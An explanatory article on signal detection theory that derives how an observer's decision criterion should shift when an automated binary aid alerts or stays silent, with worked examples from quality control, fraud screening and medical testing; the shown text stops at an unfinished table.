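# Cue-contingent decision criteria: how far an observer should shift the threshold for an automated cue

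## What are a decision criterion and an automated cue?

An inspector looks at each part from a production line and either passes it or discards it as faulty. An automated detector scans the same parts, and a lamp lights whenever its reading crosses a preset limit. The lamp sometimes lights for an intact part or stays dark for a faulty one. The inspector can also make mistakes, since a faint line on the metal could be a crack or a smear of oil. The inspector must therefore decide how suspicious a part has to look before discarding it.

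That standard is the inspector's decision criterion, the strength of evidence an observer requires before deciding that the thing they are looking for is present. The lamp is an automated cue. An observer who uses a cue well holds two criteria, a laxer one for parts that light the lamp and a stricter one for parts that don't. Researchers call these cue-contingent criteria.

Many devices put their users in the inspector's position. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues) lists smoke alarms, collision warnings in cars and aircraft, and intensive care alarms, all of which have two outputs. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) describes automated factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms as places where an automatic monitor alerts a human one.

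### Evidence and its two distributions

The standard account of such decisions is signal detection theory, which grew out of engineers' work on signals in noisy communication channels. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, dates the theory's earliest papers to 1954. The theory distinguishes two states of the world, called "signal" when the thing to be detected is present and "noise" when it is absent. For the inspector, a faulty part is a signal and an intact part is noise.

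Landy's example is a walker on a foggy night who hears something like footsteps and sees a vague outline ahead. The theory assumes that the walker combines these impressions into a single number, the evidence. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next even if nothing in the street has changed, partly because fog and light vary and partly because nerve cells respond differently to identical stimuli. Over many occasions, the evidence therefore forms two distributions, one for when someone is there (signal) and one for when no one is (noise). These overlap, so a middling value could have come from either.

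In the simplest version, both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) with the same spread. The observer's sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the distributions coincide and the observer can only guess. An observer who places the threshold midway between the averages gets 69% of cases right at d' = 1 and 84% at d' = 2.

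O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, point out that an operator can read a temperature gauge perfectly and still not know whether the cooling system has failed, because working and failing systems produce overlapping ranges of temperature. The same mathematics applies whether the uncertainty comes from the machine and its readings or from a faint sight or sound.

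A yes-or-no decision about whether a signal is present can end in four ways. For an inspector, discarding a faulty part is a hit and passing it is a miss, while discarding an intact part is a false alarm and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate describe all four outcomes, because the miss rate is one minus the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate. With d' fixed, the observer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A lower threshold catches more faulty parts but also discards more intact ones.

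### One threshold, two scales

There are two common ways to state where the threshold lies. The cutoff, c, is its position on the evidence axis, with zero at the midpoint between the two averages. A negative cutoff leans towards "yes" and a positive one towards "no". (Some texts, Landy's among them, count from the average of the noise distribution instead, which adds d'/2 to every value.)

The criterion, β, states the same threshold as a likelihood ratio: how much more probable that exact amount of evidence is under signal than under noise. At the midpoint the two curves cross, so β = 1. With averages at −d'/2 and +d'/2, dividing one normal curve by the other and taking the logarithm leaves a very simple result:

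ln β = c × d'

With d' = 1, a cutoff of c = 1 corresponds to β = 2.7, so the observer says "yes" only when the evidence is at least 2.7 times as probable under signal as under noise. The logarithm of β is convenient because it is zero for a neutral observer, negative for a lenient one and positive for a strict one.

We infer an observer's threshold from the hit and false-alarm rates, since we can't observe it directly. Let z convert a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Then d' is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and c, the cutoff's distance from the midpoint, is minus half the sum of the two z-values. In Landy's example, an observer has 47 hits on 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms on 60 noise trials. The z-values are 0.784 and −0.385, so d' = 1.17. The observer leans slightly towards "yes", with c = −0.20 and ln β = −0.23.

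### The best criterion without a cue

Suppose the inspector, after considering all the evidence about a part, puts the probability that it is faulty at P. Discarding the part risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − P) times the cost of a false alarm. Passing it risks a miss, with an expected cost of P times the cost of a miss. Discarding is the better choice when the odds of a fault, P/(1 − P), exceed U, the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The threshold should therefore be where the odds equal U.

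The odds after looking at the part are, by Bayes' theorem, the odds before looking multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If p is the proportion of parts that are faulty, the odds before looking are p/(1 − p). Putting the two steps together gives the likelihood ratio at which the answer should turn from "no" to "yes":

β = [(1 − p)/p] × U

Each cost in U is the difference in payoff between the correct response and the error. If discarding a faulty part earns 1 and passing it loses 3, a miss costs 4. If passing an intact part earns 1 and discarding it loses 1, a false alarm costs 2, so U = 2/4 = ½.

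Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, use this value of U for an observer with d' = 1. When half of all parts are faulty, the fraction in brackets equals 1, so β = 0.5, and ln β and the cutoff are both −0.693. The inspector then catches 88% of the faulty parts but also discards 58% of the intact ones. If a false alarm costs one unit and a miss two, this cutoff costs about 40 units per hundred parts, compared with about 46 for the neutral midpoint, which gives 69% hits and 31% false alarms.

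If only one part in ten is faulty and the costs stay the same, the bracket becomes 9 and β rises to 4.5, so ln β is 1.50. At d' = 1 the best cutoff is also 1.50, and the inspector catches only 16% of the faulty parts while discarding 2% of the intact ones. The cutoff is this strict because intact parts are so common that most moderately suspicious parts are intact. A more sensitive inspector, at d' = 2, should use the same β of 4.5, but the cutoff is then 0.75, which gives 60% hits and 4% false alarms. The best β depends only on how common signals are and what errors cost, but the best cutoff also depends on the observer's sensitivity.

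The two influences add in logarithms: ln β = ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln U. They often have opposite effects. Landy's examples are airport baggage screening and mammogram reading, where signals are very rare, which favors a strict criterion, but a miss can be disastrous, which favors a lenient one. If one bag in 1,000 held a weapon and a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the two terms would cancel and the best criterion would be the neutral β = 1.

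### The aid as a second detector

The aid that controls the lamp has the same problem as the inspector. Its sensor readings tend to be higher for faulty parts, but the distributions for faulty and good parts overlap, and the lamp lights when a reading passes a threshold. The aid therefore has its own sensitivity, d'A, on the same scale as the observer's, d'H.

O'Brien and Feldman used this common scale in an experiment. Operators used four gauges and an automated adviser to judge whether a system was working or had failed. Each gauge had a d' of 0.65, and the four together had 1.30. The experimenters varied the adviser's d' from 0.19, far worse than the gauges, to 2.77, far better.

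The aid's threshold is separate from its sensitivity. Botzer and colleagues note that technology limits how well a device can tell the two states apart, but a manufacturer or user can often shift its threshold at will. A cook making a stir-fry may want a smoke alarm that goes off less readily, while a quality control team may want a more readily triggered detector after damaged products have reached the shops. An aid with d'A = 1 and a cutoff of −0.3 lights the lamp for 79% of faulty parts and 42% of intact ones. Raising the cutoff to +0.3 lowers these rates to 58% and 21%.

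The observer usually sees only whether the lamp is on. Two numbers describe how good the lamp is as evidence. The aid's hit rate, H, is the proportion of signals that set off the cue, and its false-alarm rate, F, is the proportion of noise cases that do. Botzer and colleagues call H and F diagnostic values. They stay the same however common signals are, as long as the detector and the kinds of faults and intact parts stay the same.

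An inspector looking at a lit lamp, however, wants to know something else, namely how likely this part is to be faulty. That is the cue's positive predictive value. The negative predictive value is the probability that a part is intact when the lamp is dark. Bayes' theorem gives both:

positive predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

negative predictive value = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

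Both formulas contain p, so the predictive values change with the base rate even when the aid stays the same. For example, suppose an aid with H = 0.80 and F = 0.10 checks 1,000 parts from each of two production lines.

| | 10% of parts faulty | 1% of parts faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty parts that light the lamp | 80 of 100 | 8 of 10 |
| Intact parts that light the lamp | 90 of 900 | 99 of 990 |
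| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170 (47%) | 8 of 107 (7%) |
| Negative predictive value | 810 of 830 (98%) | 891 of 893 (99.8%) |

The aid distinguishes faults from non-faults equally well on both lines, but nearly half of the lit lamps on the first line indicate a real fault, compared with one in fourteen on the second.

The difference can reverse the right decision. Botzer and colleagues studied people who could not see a product and had to accept or discard it based only on a cue, red for faulty and green for intact. The best choice then depends only on the predictive values and the payoffs. If a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, discarding a red-cued part is the better choice when the positive predictive value is above one third. With the aid in the table, the person should discard every red-cued part on the first line and accept every one on the second.

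### Where the idea of two criteria came from

An inspector who can also see the part can let the lamp change how much visible evidence they require, rather than simply obeying or ignoring it. In *Influence of Correlated Visual Cues on Auditory Signal Detection*, Kinchla, Townsend and colleagues (1965) tested an early form of this idea. On each trial, one of two lights came on, and then students listened for a faint tone that came in one of two short intervals of noise. For nine days the lights were unrelated to the tone. Then, without telling the students, the experimenters made the tone come in the first interval on three quarters of the trials with one light and on one quarter of the trials with the other. Their model assumed that such a cue does not change the listener's sensitivity but produces a separate response bias for each light.

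Murrell (1977) applied the idea to visual search. As Meyer and Kuchar describe the experiment, people looked for one longer line among 16, arranged in four groups of four, and in some conditions a cue signaled that the line was present or indicated its group. Meyer and Kuchar credit Murrell with the rule that relates the two criteria to the quality of the cue. Robinson and Sorkin (1985) then gave the scheme its usual name, the contingent criterion model, and applied it to computer-aided detection. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, call it the most common account of how people use yes-or-no aids. In the model, the observer receives the aid's output first, then compares their own evidence with a lenient criterion if the cue is present and a strict one if it is absent.

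## How should the criterion differ when the cue is present and when it is absent?

In the contingent criterion model, both criteria come from the rule for an unaided observer, β = [(1 − p)/p] × U. The cue changes only the prior odds of a signal in that rule.

### Deriving the two criteria

In the production line example, 10% of parts are faulty, and the lamp lights for 80% of faulty parts and 10% of intact ones. Before the lamp responds, the odds that a part is faulty are 1 to 9. Of every 1,000 parts, 80 faulty and 90 intact ones light the lamp, so a lit lamp raises the odds to 8 to 9, multiplying them by H/F = 8. The other 20 faulty and 810 intact parts leave the lamp dark, so a dark lamp lowers the odds to 2 to 81, dividing them by (1 − F)/(1 − H) = 4.5.

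By Bayes' theorem, the same holds for any base rate and any aid:

odds of a signal, cue present = [p/(1 − p)] × H/F

odds of a signal, cue absent = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − H)/(1 − F)

The inspector then examines the part. What they see multiplies the odds again, this time by the likelihood ratio of their own evidence. (This second multiplication is valid only if the aid and the inspector err independently.) As before, the criterion is the likelihood ratio at which the odds exactly equal U, the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss:

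β(present) = [(1 − p)/p] × U × F/H

β(absent) = [(1 − p)/p] × U × (1 − F)/(1 − H)

Each formula multiplies the unaided criterion by a factor that depends only on the aid. If the lamp lights more often for faulty parts than for intact ones, F/H is below 1 and (1 − F)/(1 − H) is above 1, so the criterion is lower than the unaided one when the lamp lights and higher when it stays dark. On the production line above, with equal costs for the two errors, the unaided β of 9 falls to 1.125 when the lamp lights and rises to 40.5 when it stays dark.

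An inspector could reach the same decisions with a single criterion. They would multiply the likelihood ratio of their own evidence by 8 if the lamp is lit, or divide it by 4.5 if it is dark, and discard the part if the result exceeded 9. The total evidence needed to discard a part is the same whether the lamp is lit or dark. But because a lit lamp is evidence of a fault and a dark lamp is evidence against one, the inspector needs stronger evidence of their own when the lamp is dark.

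### The same criteria from predictive values

The rule often appears in another form. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, model an operator who decides whether a weapon should engage an object that an automated module has classified as a target or as noise. They take the unaided formula and replace the base rate with the probability of a target given the module's classification. Bartlett and McCarley do the same for the case in which both errors cost the same. With PPV and NPV for the positive and negative predictive values, the criteria become:

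β(present) = U × (1 − PPV)/PPV

β(absent) = U × NPV/(1 − NPV)

These are the same two criteria as before. PPV and 1 − PPV have the same denominator, pH + (1 − p)F, so (1 − PPV)/PPV reduces to (1 − p)F/(pH), which is [(1 − p)/p] × F/H. Similarly, for the negative predictive value, NPV/(1 − NPV) reduces to (1 − p)(1 − F)/[p(1 − H)].

Which form is easier to use depends on what the observer knows. An inspector with a log of past lamps and confirmed faults can calculate the predictive value directly, as the proportion of lit lamps that coincided with a fault. A manufacturer who has tested the aid on parts known to be faulty or intact has H and F instead. Those rates carry over more easily to a new production line, because only p needs updating.

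The predictive values already include the base rate, which is easy to count twice. On the line with 10% faulty parts, the positive predictive value is 80/170, which gives the correct β of 1.125 at equal costs. An inspector who multiplied this β by the 9-to-1 odds against a fault would get about 10. That is stricter than the 9 they would use without the aid, so a lit lamp would make them less willing to discard the part.

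### An aid that alerts readily

Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which d' = 1 for both the aid and the observer (d'A = d'H = 1). The aid's cutoff is −0.3 (H = 79%, F = 42%), half of all parts are faulty, and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. Because d'H = 1, ln β equals the observer's cutoff.

| | No aid | Lamp lit | Lamp dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor from the aid | none | 0.534 | 2.734 |
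| β | 0.500 | 0.267 | 1.367 |
| Cutoff | −0.693 | −1.321 | 0.313 |
| Chance of discarding a faulty part | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Chance of discarding an intact part | 58% | 79% | 21% |

The two cutoffs divide the evidence axis into three regions. Above 0.313, the inspector should discard the part even if the lamp is dark, and below −1.321 they should pass it even if the lamp is lit. Between the cutoffs, they should discard the part if the lamp is lit and pass it if the lamp is dark. About 39% of faulty parts and 59% of intact ones fall in this middle region, so the lamp determines the decision in roughly half of all cases.

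The dark lamp moves the cutoff by 1.01 and the lit lamp by only 0.63 because the aid is set leniently. The lamp lights for 42% of intact parts and only 1.9 times as often for faulty ones, so a lit lamp is weak evidence of a fault. It stays dark for 58% of intact parts and 21% of faulty ones, a ratio of 2.7. An aid that alerts this readily therefore gives more information when it does not alert.

Silence moves the criterion further than an alarm whenever H + F is greater than 1, which happens when the aid's own cutoff lies below the midpoint of its two distributions. If a technician raised the aid's cutoff from −0.3 to +0.3, H and F would drop to 58% and 21%, and an alarm would move the criterion further than silence. The inspector's best cutoffs would then be −1.70 with the lamp lit and −0.07 with the lamp dark. The aid would distinguish faulty parts from intact ones just as well as before,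 but the inspector would have to relearn both thresholds. With a miss twice as costly as a false alarm, the inspector should now lean very slightly towards discarding a part even when the lamp is dark.

### Base rates and costs cancel from the difference

The criterion shift is the difference between the two criteria in logarithms. Subtracting ln β(present) from ln β(absent) removes everything that the two formulas share, which is the whole unaided criterion. Only the aid's hit and false-alarm rates remain:

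Δ ln β = ln[(1 − F)/(1 − H)] − ln(F/H) = ln{H(1 − F)/[F(1 − H)]}

The fraction in curly brackets is the number of times greater the odds of a signal are after an alarm than after silence. In medical testing it goes by the name of diagnostic odds ratio. For the readily alerting aid above, it is 5.1, and the shift is 1.63. (Meyer and Kuchar subtract in the opposite order, which gives the same number with a minus sign.)

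An aid with H = 0.9 and F = 0.1 has an odds ratio of 81, so Δ ln β is 4.4 wherever people use it:

| Base rate and costs | ln β, no aid | ln β, cue present | ln β, cue absent | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half signals, equal costs | 0.0 | −2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 10% signals, equal costs | 2.2 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1% signals, equal costs | 4.6 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| 1% signals, a miss 10 times as costly | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

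The base rate and the costs determine where the pair of criteria lies on the scale, and the aid determines the distance between them. An inspector who moves from a line with 10% faulty parts to one with 1% should raise both criteria by 2.4. If customer complaints about faulty parts raise the cost of a miss, the inspector should lower both criteria equally.

Error costs cancel out of the shift only if they are the same whatever the aid's output. A miss can be worse for the person responsible if it follows a warning. Douer and Meyer (2023) recount in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to an unauthorized trader in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and the two heads of the equities business resigned over that failure. If the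 cost of a miss is twice as high after an alarm as after no alarm, ln β(present) drops by a further 0.69 and the shift grows by the same amount.

### The distance between cutoffs depends on the observer

The observer's own sensitivity, d'H, does not appear in the formula for Δ ln β. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that the best difference between the cutoffs is also independent of d'H, but that is a slip. A cutoff is ln β divided by d'H, so the distance between the two cutoffs is:

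c(absent) − c(present) = Δ ln β / d'H

The error doesn't affect their worked example because d'H is 1 there, and dividing by 1 changes nothing. The difference is clear in the best values that Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, calculated for an experiment with 60 students. The students played quality control workers and judged from a rectangle's height whether an item was intact or defective. The cue was a small square on the screen that turned red or green. The experimenters set the students' sensitivity at 1 or 2.3 by changing how much the heights of the two kinds of item overlapped, and used aids with the same two sensitivities.

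| Best distance between cutoffs | Observer with d'H = 1 | Observer with d'H = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Aid with d'A = 1 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Aid with d'A = 2.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Multiplying each distance by the observer's sensitivity, d'H, gives the same criterion shift across each row, 1.6 for the weaker aid and 3.9 for the stronger one. This is because a step of one standard deviation along the evidence axis changes the log likelihood ratio by d'H. For a sensitive observer, a slightly taller rectangle is much stronger evidence of a defect, so a small shift in the cutoff is enough to offset the cue.

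Douer and Meyer prove that in their 2018 model, both criteria stay fixed as the human's sensitivity rises, while the two cutoffs move towards each other and towards zero. They describe this as the human giving less weight to the automation, though in one sense the weight is constant, since a red square adds the same amount to the log odds for every observer. The cue changes the response in fewer cases as sensitivity rises. In the experiment, the base rate and the payoffs offset each other, so the best unaided cutoff was zero and the two aided cutoffs were equally far on either side of it. With the weaker aid, they were at ±0.81 for the less sensitive students and ±0.35 for the more sensitive ones. The cue determines the response to items between the cutoffs, which make up just over half of all items for the less sensitive students and about 15% for the more sensitive ones.

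Anyone comparing how strongly people respond to an aid should therefore convert their cutoffs to ln β first. Suppose two students use the weaker aid and each keep their two cutoffs 1.2 apart on the evidence axis. The student with d' = 1 has shifted ln β by 1.2, less than the ideal 1.6, while the student with d' = 2.3 has shifted it by 2.8, far more than the ideal.

### When signals are rare

Bank fraud is a typical rare signal. Douer and Meyer note that anti-fraud systems produce too many false positives, and that bank employees decide whether a flagged transaction really is an attempted fraud. Suppose that 1% of transactions are fraudulent, and that an aid flags 90% of the frauds and 10% of the honest transactions. Suppose also that the employee has d'H = 2, and that blocking an honest transaction is as bad as letting a fraud through.

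Without the aid, β is 99, because honest transactions outnumber frauds by 99 to 1. The natural logarithm of 99 is 4.60, and dividing by the employee's d' of 2 gives a cutoff of 2.30. If the aid flags the transaction, β is divided by 9, which gives 11 and lowers the cutoff to 1.20. If the aid does not flag the transaction, β is multiplied by 9, which gives 891 and raises the cutoff to 3.40.

The flag moves the cutoff almost halfway to neutral, but 1.20 is still quite strict. The employee should block a flagged transaction only if its details are at least 11 times as probable for a fraud as for an honest payment. Among 10,000 transactions, the aid flags 90 of the 100 frauds and 990 of the 9,900 honest payments. A flag is good evidence of fraud, but frauds are so rare that only one flag in twelve is correct.

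An employee who blocked every flagged transaction would make 1,000 errors in those 10,000 cases: 990 honest payments blocked and 10 frauds missed. Blocking nothing would produce only 100 errors. With the two ideal cutoffs, the employee misses 62 frauds and blocks 14 honest payments, for 76 errors. Without the aid, an employee using the best single cutoff would miss 90 frauds and block 5 honest payments, for 95 errors. The aid therefore reduces errors here even though the employee overrules most of its alarms.

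The employee would be neutral after a flag if missing a fraud were 11 times as bad as blocking an honest payment. If the costs were equal and the aid still caught 90% of frauds, it would have to flag only about 0.9% of honest transactions, compared with 10% in the example, for the employee to be neutral. In general, an alarm justifies leaning towards "yes" only when H/F exceeds the unaided β.

### A silent aid is not the same as no aid

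In the fraud example, an employee whose aid is silent should use a cutoff of 3.40, and an employee without an aid should use 2.30. Both see the same transaction without a flag, but the first knows that a detector has checked it. The detector misses only one fraud in ten, so the absence of a flag lowers the probability of fraud from 1 in 100 to 1 in 892.

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. According to Douer and Meyer, a compliant operator turns quickly to an alarm and acts on it, while a reliant one attends to other tasks while the system is silent, trusting it to signal any problem. An observer can do one without the other. For example, someone who treats an alarm as informative but silence as simply normal would lower their criterion when the alarm sounds and keep their unaided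 criterion when it doesn't. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, this inspector would discard 58% of the intact parts for which the lamp stays dark, while the right cutoff would discard only 21%.

Douer and Meyer suggest measuring compliance and reliance by how far the corresponding cutoff lies from zero and from its best value. Zero is a sensible reference point in their experiment because it is the best cutoff without an aid. It would be misleading for the bank employee, whose ideal cutoff after a flag is 1.20. That is on the "no" side of zero, so an employee who responds perfectly to the alarm could seem to be ignoring it. The unaided cutoff of 2.30 is the better baseline.

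The opposite mistake is to treat an aid that has failed as one that is working and has detected no fault. Suppose the bulb burns out in Meyer and Kuchar's example and the inspector doesn't notice. The lamp is now dark for every part, so the inspector always applies the strict cutoff of 0.313. They catch 57% of faulty parts, compared with the 88% they would catch if they knew they were working alone. If a false alarm counts as a loss of one unit and a miss as a loss of two, their errors add up to a loss of about 53 units per hundred parts, compared with about 40 for an inspector who knows they have no aid.

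An unlit lamp can mean either "all clear" or "out of order". A separate light for each output removes the ambiguity. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, the square was red for a suspected defect and green for an item the aid had classified as intact, so a blank square could not mean "all clear".

### The joint hit and false-alarm rates

An observer who uses two criteria has a separate hit rate and false-alarm rate for each. Calculating how observer and aid perform together means averaging over the aid's outputs. *Online Supplement 1*, a technical note to a psychology article on aided detection, treats the joint hit rate as a mixture of signals that the aid detected and signals that it missed. The joint false-alarm rate is likewise a mixture of noise cases that set off the aid and noise cases that did not:

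joint hit rate = H × hit rate(present) + (1 − H) × hit rate(absent)

joint false-alarm rate = F × false-alarm rate(present) + (1 − F) × false-alarm rate(absent)

The rates marked "present" and "absent" are the observer's own. For the matching cutoff c, the hit rate is Φ(d'H/2 − c) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d'H/2 − c), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Both mixtures hold for any pair of cutoffs, optimal or not.

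In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the aid detects 78.8% of faulty parts, and the inspector discards 96.6% of those. The inspector also discards 57.4% of the 21.2% that the aid misses, so the joint hit rate is 0.788 × 0.966 + 0.212 × 0.574 = 0.883. The aid wrongly flags 42.1% of intact parts, and the inspector discards 79.4% of those and 20.8% of the rest, so the joint false-alarm rate is 0.421 × 0.794 + 0.579 × 0.208 = 0.455. With the aid, the inspector catches almost exactly the same share of faulty parts as without it, but discards about 45% of intact parts instead of 58%.

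The difference between the z-values of these two rates is the aided sensitivity, the d' of the inspector and aid together. Here it is 1.19 − (−0.11) = 1.30, while the inspector and the aid each have a d' of 1 alone.

The accepted manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley has a misprint in the last weight of the formula for the joint false-alarm rate. The printed weight is one minus the operator's false-alarm rate after a "no" from the aid, but it should be one minus the aid's own false-alarm rate. In the example, the misprint would raise the joint false-alarm rate from 45% to 50%.

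The weights also explain the gain in sensitivity. The inspector uses the lenient cutoff for 79% of faulty parts but only 42% of intact ones, because the lamp lights more often for faulty parts. If the lamp instead lit at random for 60% of all parts, about as often as it lights in the example, and the inspector kept the same two cutoffs, both mixtures would have the same weights. The aided d' would then be about 0.72, well below the 1 that the inspector could reach by ignoring the lamp.

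## How does the best shift depend on the cue's validity?

A lamp that lights at random deserves no shift at all, and an inspector who shifts for it anyway loses sensitivity. For any other lamp, the best shift depends on its validity, meaning how well it separates faulty parts from intact ones, and equals the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio:

Δ ln β = ln{H(1 − F)/[F(1 − H)]}

Glas, Lijmer and colleagues (2003), in *The diagnostic odds ratio*, recommend this ratio as a single measure of how well a medical test performs. It ranges from zero to infinity, and a value of 1 means that the test does not distinguish ill people from healthy ones. The best shift is therefore zero when the ratio is 1, and it has no upper limit as the ratio increases.

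The formula becomes simpler if the aid is right equally often on signals and on noise. With accuracy r, the hit rate is r and the false-alarm rate is 1 − r, so the odds ratio is [r/(1 − r)]² and

Δ ln β = 2 ln[r/(1 − r)]

An alarm then lowers ln β by half of this amount, and silence raises it by the other half.

### From a worthless cue to a perfect one

The last column of the table shows how often the observer's evidence falls between the two cutoffs, where the cue decides the response. These values are for an observer with d'H = 2, when signals and noise are equally common and the two errors are equally bad.

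| Accuracy of the aid | Odds ratio | Best shift (Δ ln β) | Cases the cue decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 2.25 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 75% | 9 | 2.20 | 27% |
| 85% | 32 | 3.47 | 42% |
| 93% | 177 | 5.17 | 60% |
| 96% | 576 | 6.36 | 72% |
| 99% | 9,801 | 9.19 | 90% |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 100% |

At 50% validity, the lamp lights as often for intact parts as for faulty ones. Neither a lit nor a dark lamp changes the odds of a fault, so both criteria equal the unaided one. The same is true whenever H = F, even if both rates are high. The inspector should ignore a lamp that lights at random for 90% of all parts, even though it lights for 90% of the faulty ones.

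The percentage of correct outputs can hide this. Suppose that 10% of parts are faulty and that a lamp lights at random for 10% of all parts. The lamp is right about 82% of the time because it is usually dark and most parts are intact. An inspector who looked up 82% in the table would shift ln β by about 3, when the right shift is zero. As Glas and colleagues point out, a diagnostic test's overall accuracy depends on how common the disease is, unless the test is equally accurate on ill and healthy people. The table therefore applies only to aids that are equally accurate on signals and noise.

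At the other end, a perfect aid lights the lamp for every faulty part and for no intact one, so the criterion β is zero when the lamp is lit and infinite when it is dark. Meyer and Kuchar therefore have the observer always answer "yes" when the cue is present and never when it is absent. The inspector's own evidence no longer matters, because no impression of a part can outweigh a cue that is never wrong. The base rate and the costs don't matter either, since multiplying zero or infinity by any positive finite number leaves it unchanged.

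### Why the curve steepens

Raising an aid's accuracy from 50% to 60% adds 0.81 to the best shift, while raising it from 96% to 99% adds 2.83. The second increase has a larger effect because the shift depends on the ratio of correct outputs to errors, and near perfect accuracy, a small gain removes a large share of the remaining errors. Going from 96% to 99% cuts the error rate from 4% to 1%. Once an aid is quite accurate, each halving of its error rate adds about 1.4 to the shift.

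The difference between a 96% aid and a 99% aid can change a decision. Suppose that faulty and intact parts are equally common and that both kinds of error are equally bad. The inspector's own evidence is 50 times as probable for a faulty part as for an intact one, but the lamp is dark. With the 96% aid, a dark lamp favors "intact" by 24 to 1, so a fault is still about twice as likely as not and the inspector should discard the part. With the 99% aid, it favors "intact" by 99 to 1, so the inspector should pass the part.

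Distinguishing such aids takes a lot of testing. The standard error of the best shift here equals that of the log odds ratio, which Glas and colleagues give as the square root of 1/hits + 1/misses + 1/false alarms + 1/correct rejections, so the rarest outcomes contribute most of the uncertainty. Suppose a manufacturer tests an aid on 100 faulty and 100 intact parts. Four misses and four false alarms give an estimated shift of 6.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.9 to 7.8. One miss and one false alarm give 9.2, with an interval from 6.4 to 12.0, which overlaps the first.

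If an aid makes no errors in a test, its odds ratio has a zero in the denominator. Glas and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts. With this correction, a perfect record on 100 faulty and 100 intact parts gives a shift of 10.6. A perfect record on ten of each gives only 6.1, slightly less than the table gives for an aid known to be 96% accurate. A short run without errors is therefore no reason for an inspector to stop looking at the parts.

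### Cues that are perfect on one side

Some aids make only one kind of error. Suppose an aid lights the lamp for 60% of faulty parts and never for an intact one. A lit lamp proves that the part is faulty, so the best shift is infinite and the inspector should discard the part without examining it. A dark lamp is much weaker evidence that the part is intact, because the aid misses four faults in ten. A dark lamp multiplies β by 1/0.4 = 2.5, which raises ln β by 0.92, and the inspector still has to examine the part.

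An aid that never misses has the opposite pattern. If it lights the lamp for every faulty part and for 30% of intact ones, a part is certain to be intact when the lamp stays dark. A lit lamp lowers ln β by 1.20, and the inspector still has to sort the real faults from the false alarms.

Medical students learn these two cases as "SpPin" and "SnNout". The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford explains that SpPin means a positive result tends to rule the diagnosis in if the test has extremely high specificity (a very low false-alarm rate), say over 95%. Its example is the CAGE questionnaire for alcoholism, on which three or more positive answers have a specificity above 99%. SnNout applies to a test that rarely misses, where a negative result tends to rule the diagnosis out.

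The word "tends" is important because nearly perfect specificity doesn't guarantee that a positive result rules in a disease. A test that is positive for 5% of healthy people and 5% of ill people has 95% specificity but is worthless. Even a test with 99% specificity can fail to rule in a rare disease, for the same reason that most fraud flags in the bank example were wrong.

Milder imbalances are common. Glas and colleagues compare scans for detecting the spread of ovarian cancer to the lining of the abdomen. Ultrasound detected 69% of cases and gave false alarms in 7% of patients without such spread, while magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) detected 95% and gave false alarms in 20%. For a doctor who weighs the scan against independent evidence, a positive ultrasound should lower ln β by 2.3 and a positive MRI by only 1.6. A negative ultrasound should raise it by 1.1 and a negative MRI by 2.8.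 A doctor who knew only the total shifts, 3.4 for ultrasound and 4.3 for MRI, could not tell that ultrasound gives more information when it is positive and MRI when it is negative.

### Cues that are wrong more often than right

If the lamp lights more often for intact parts than for faulty ones, the odds ratio is below 1, its logarithm is negative, and the best shift reverses. The inspector should demand more evidence before calling a part faulty when the lamp is lit, and less when it is dark. For an aid that is right on 25% of faulty parts and 25% of intact ones, Δ ln β is −2.20, the same size as for a 75% aid but in the opposite direction.

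An aid that is wrong more than half the time is as informative as one that is right that often, provided that the inspector knows it is reversed. Flach (2007), in *UAI'07 tutorial on ROC analysis*, notes that inverting the predictions of a worse-than-random classifier makes it better than random. Inverting an aid that is always wrong makes it perfect. Glas and colleagues treat an odds ratio below 1 as a sign that someone has interpreted the test improperly, and a technician who found a reversed lamp would probably correct the wiring. An inspector who doesn't know about the reversal does worse by following the cue than by ignoring it.

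The direction of the shift depends only on whether H is larger or smaller than F, so a cue with low overall accuracy is not necessarily reversed. Suppose that 10% of parts are faulty and that the lamp lights for 95% of them, but also for 60% of intact parts. The lamp is wrong on more than half of all parts, but it is still more likely to light for a faulty part than for an intact one. The shift therefore has its usual direction, and its size is 2.5, which is larger than for an aid with 75% accuracy.

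### How the aid's threshold divides the shift

How the shift divides between alarm and silence depends on both the aid's sensitivity, d'A, and the aid's own threshold. The table shows one aid with d'A = 1 as its threshold moves from very lenient to very strict.

| Aid's cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Effect of alarm on ln β | Effect of silence on ln β | Best shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
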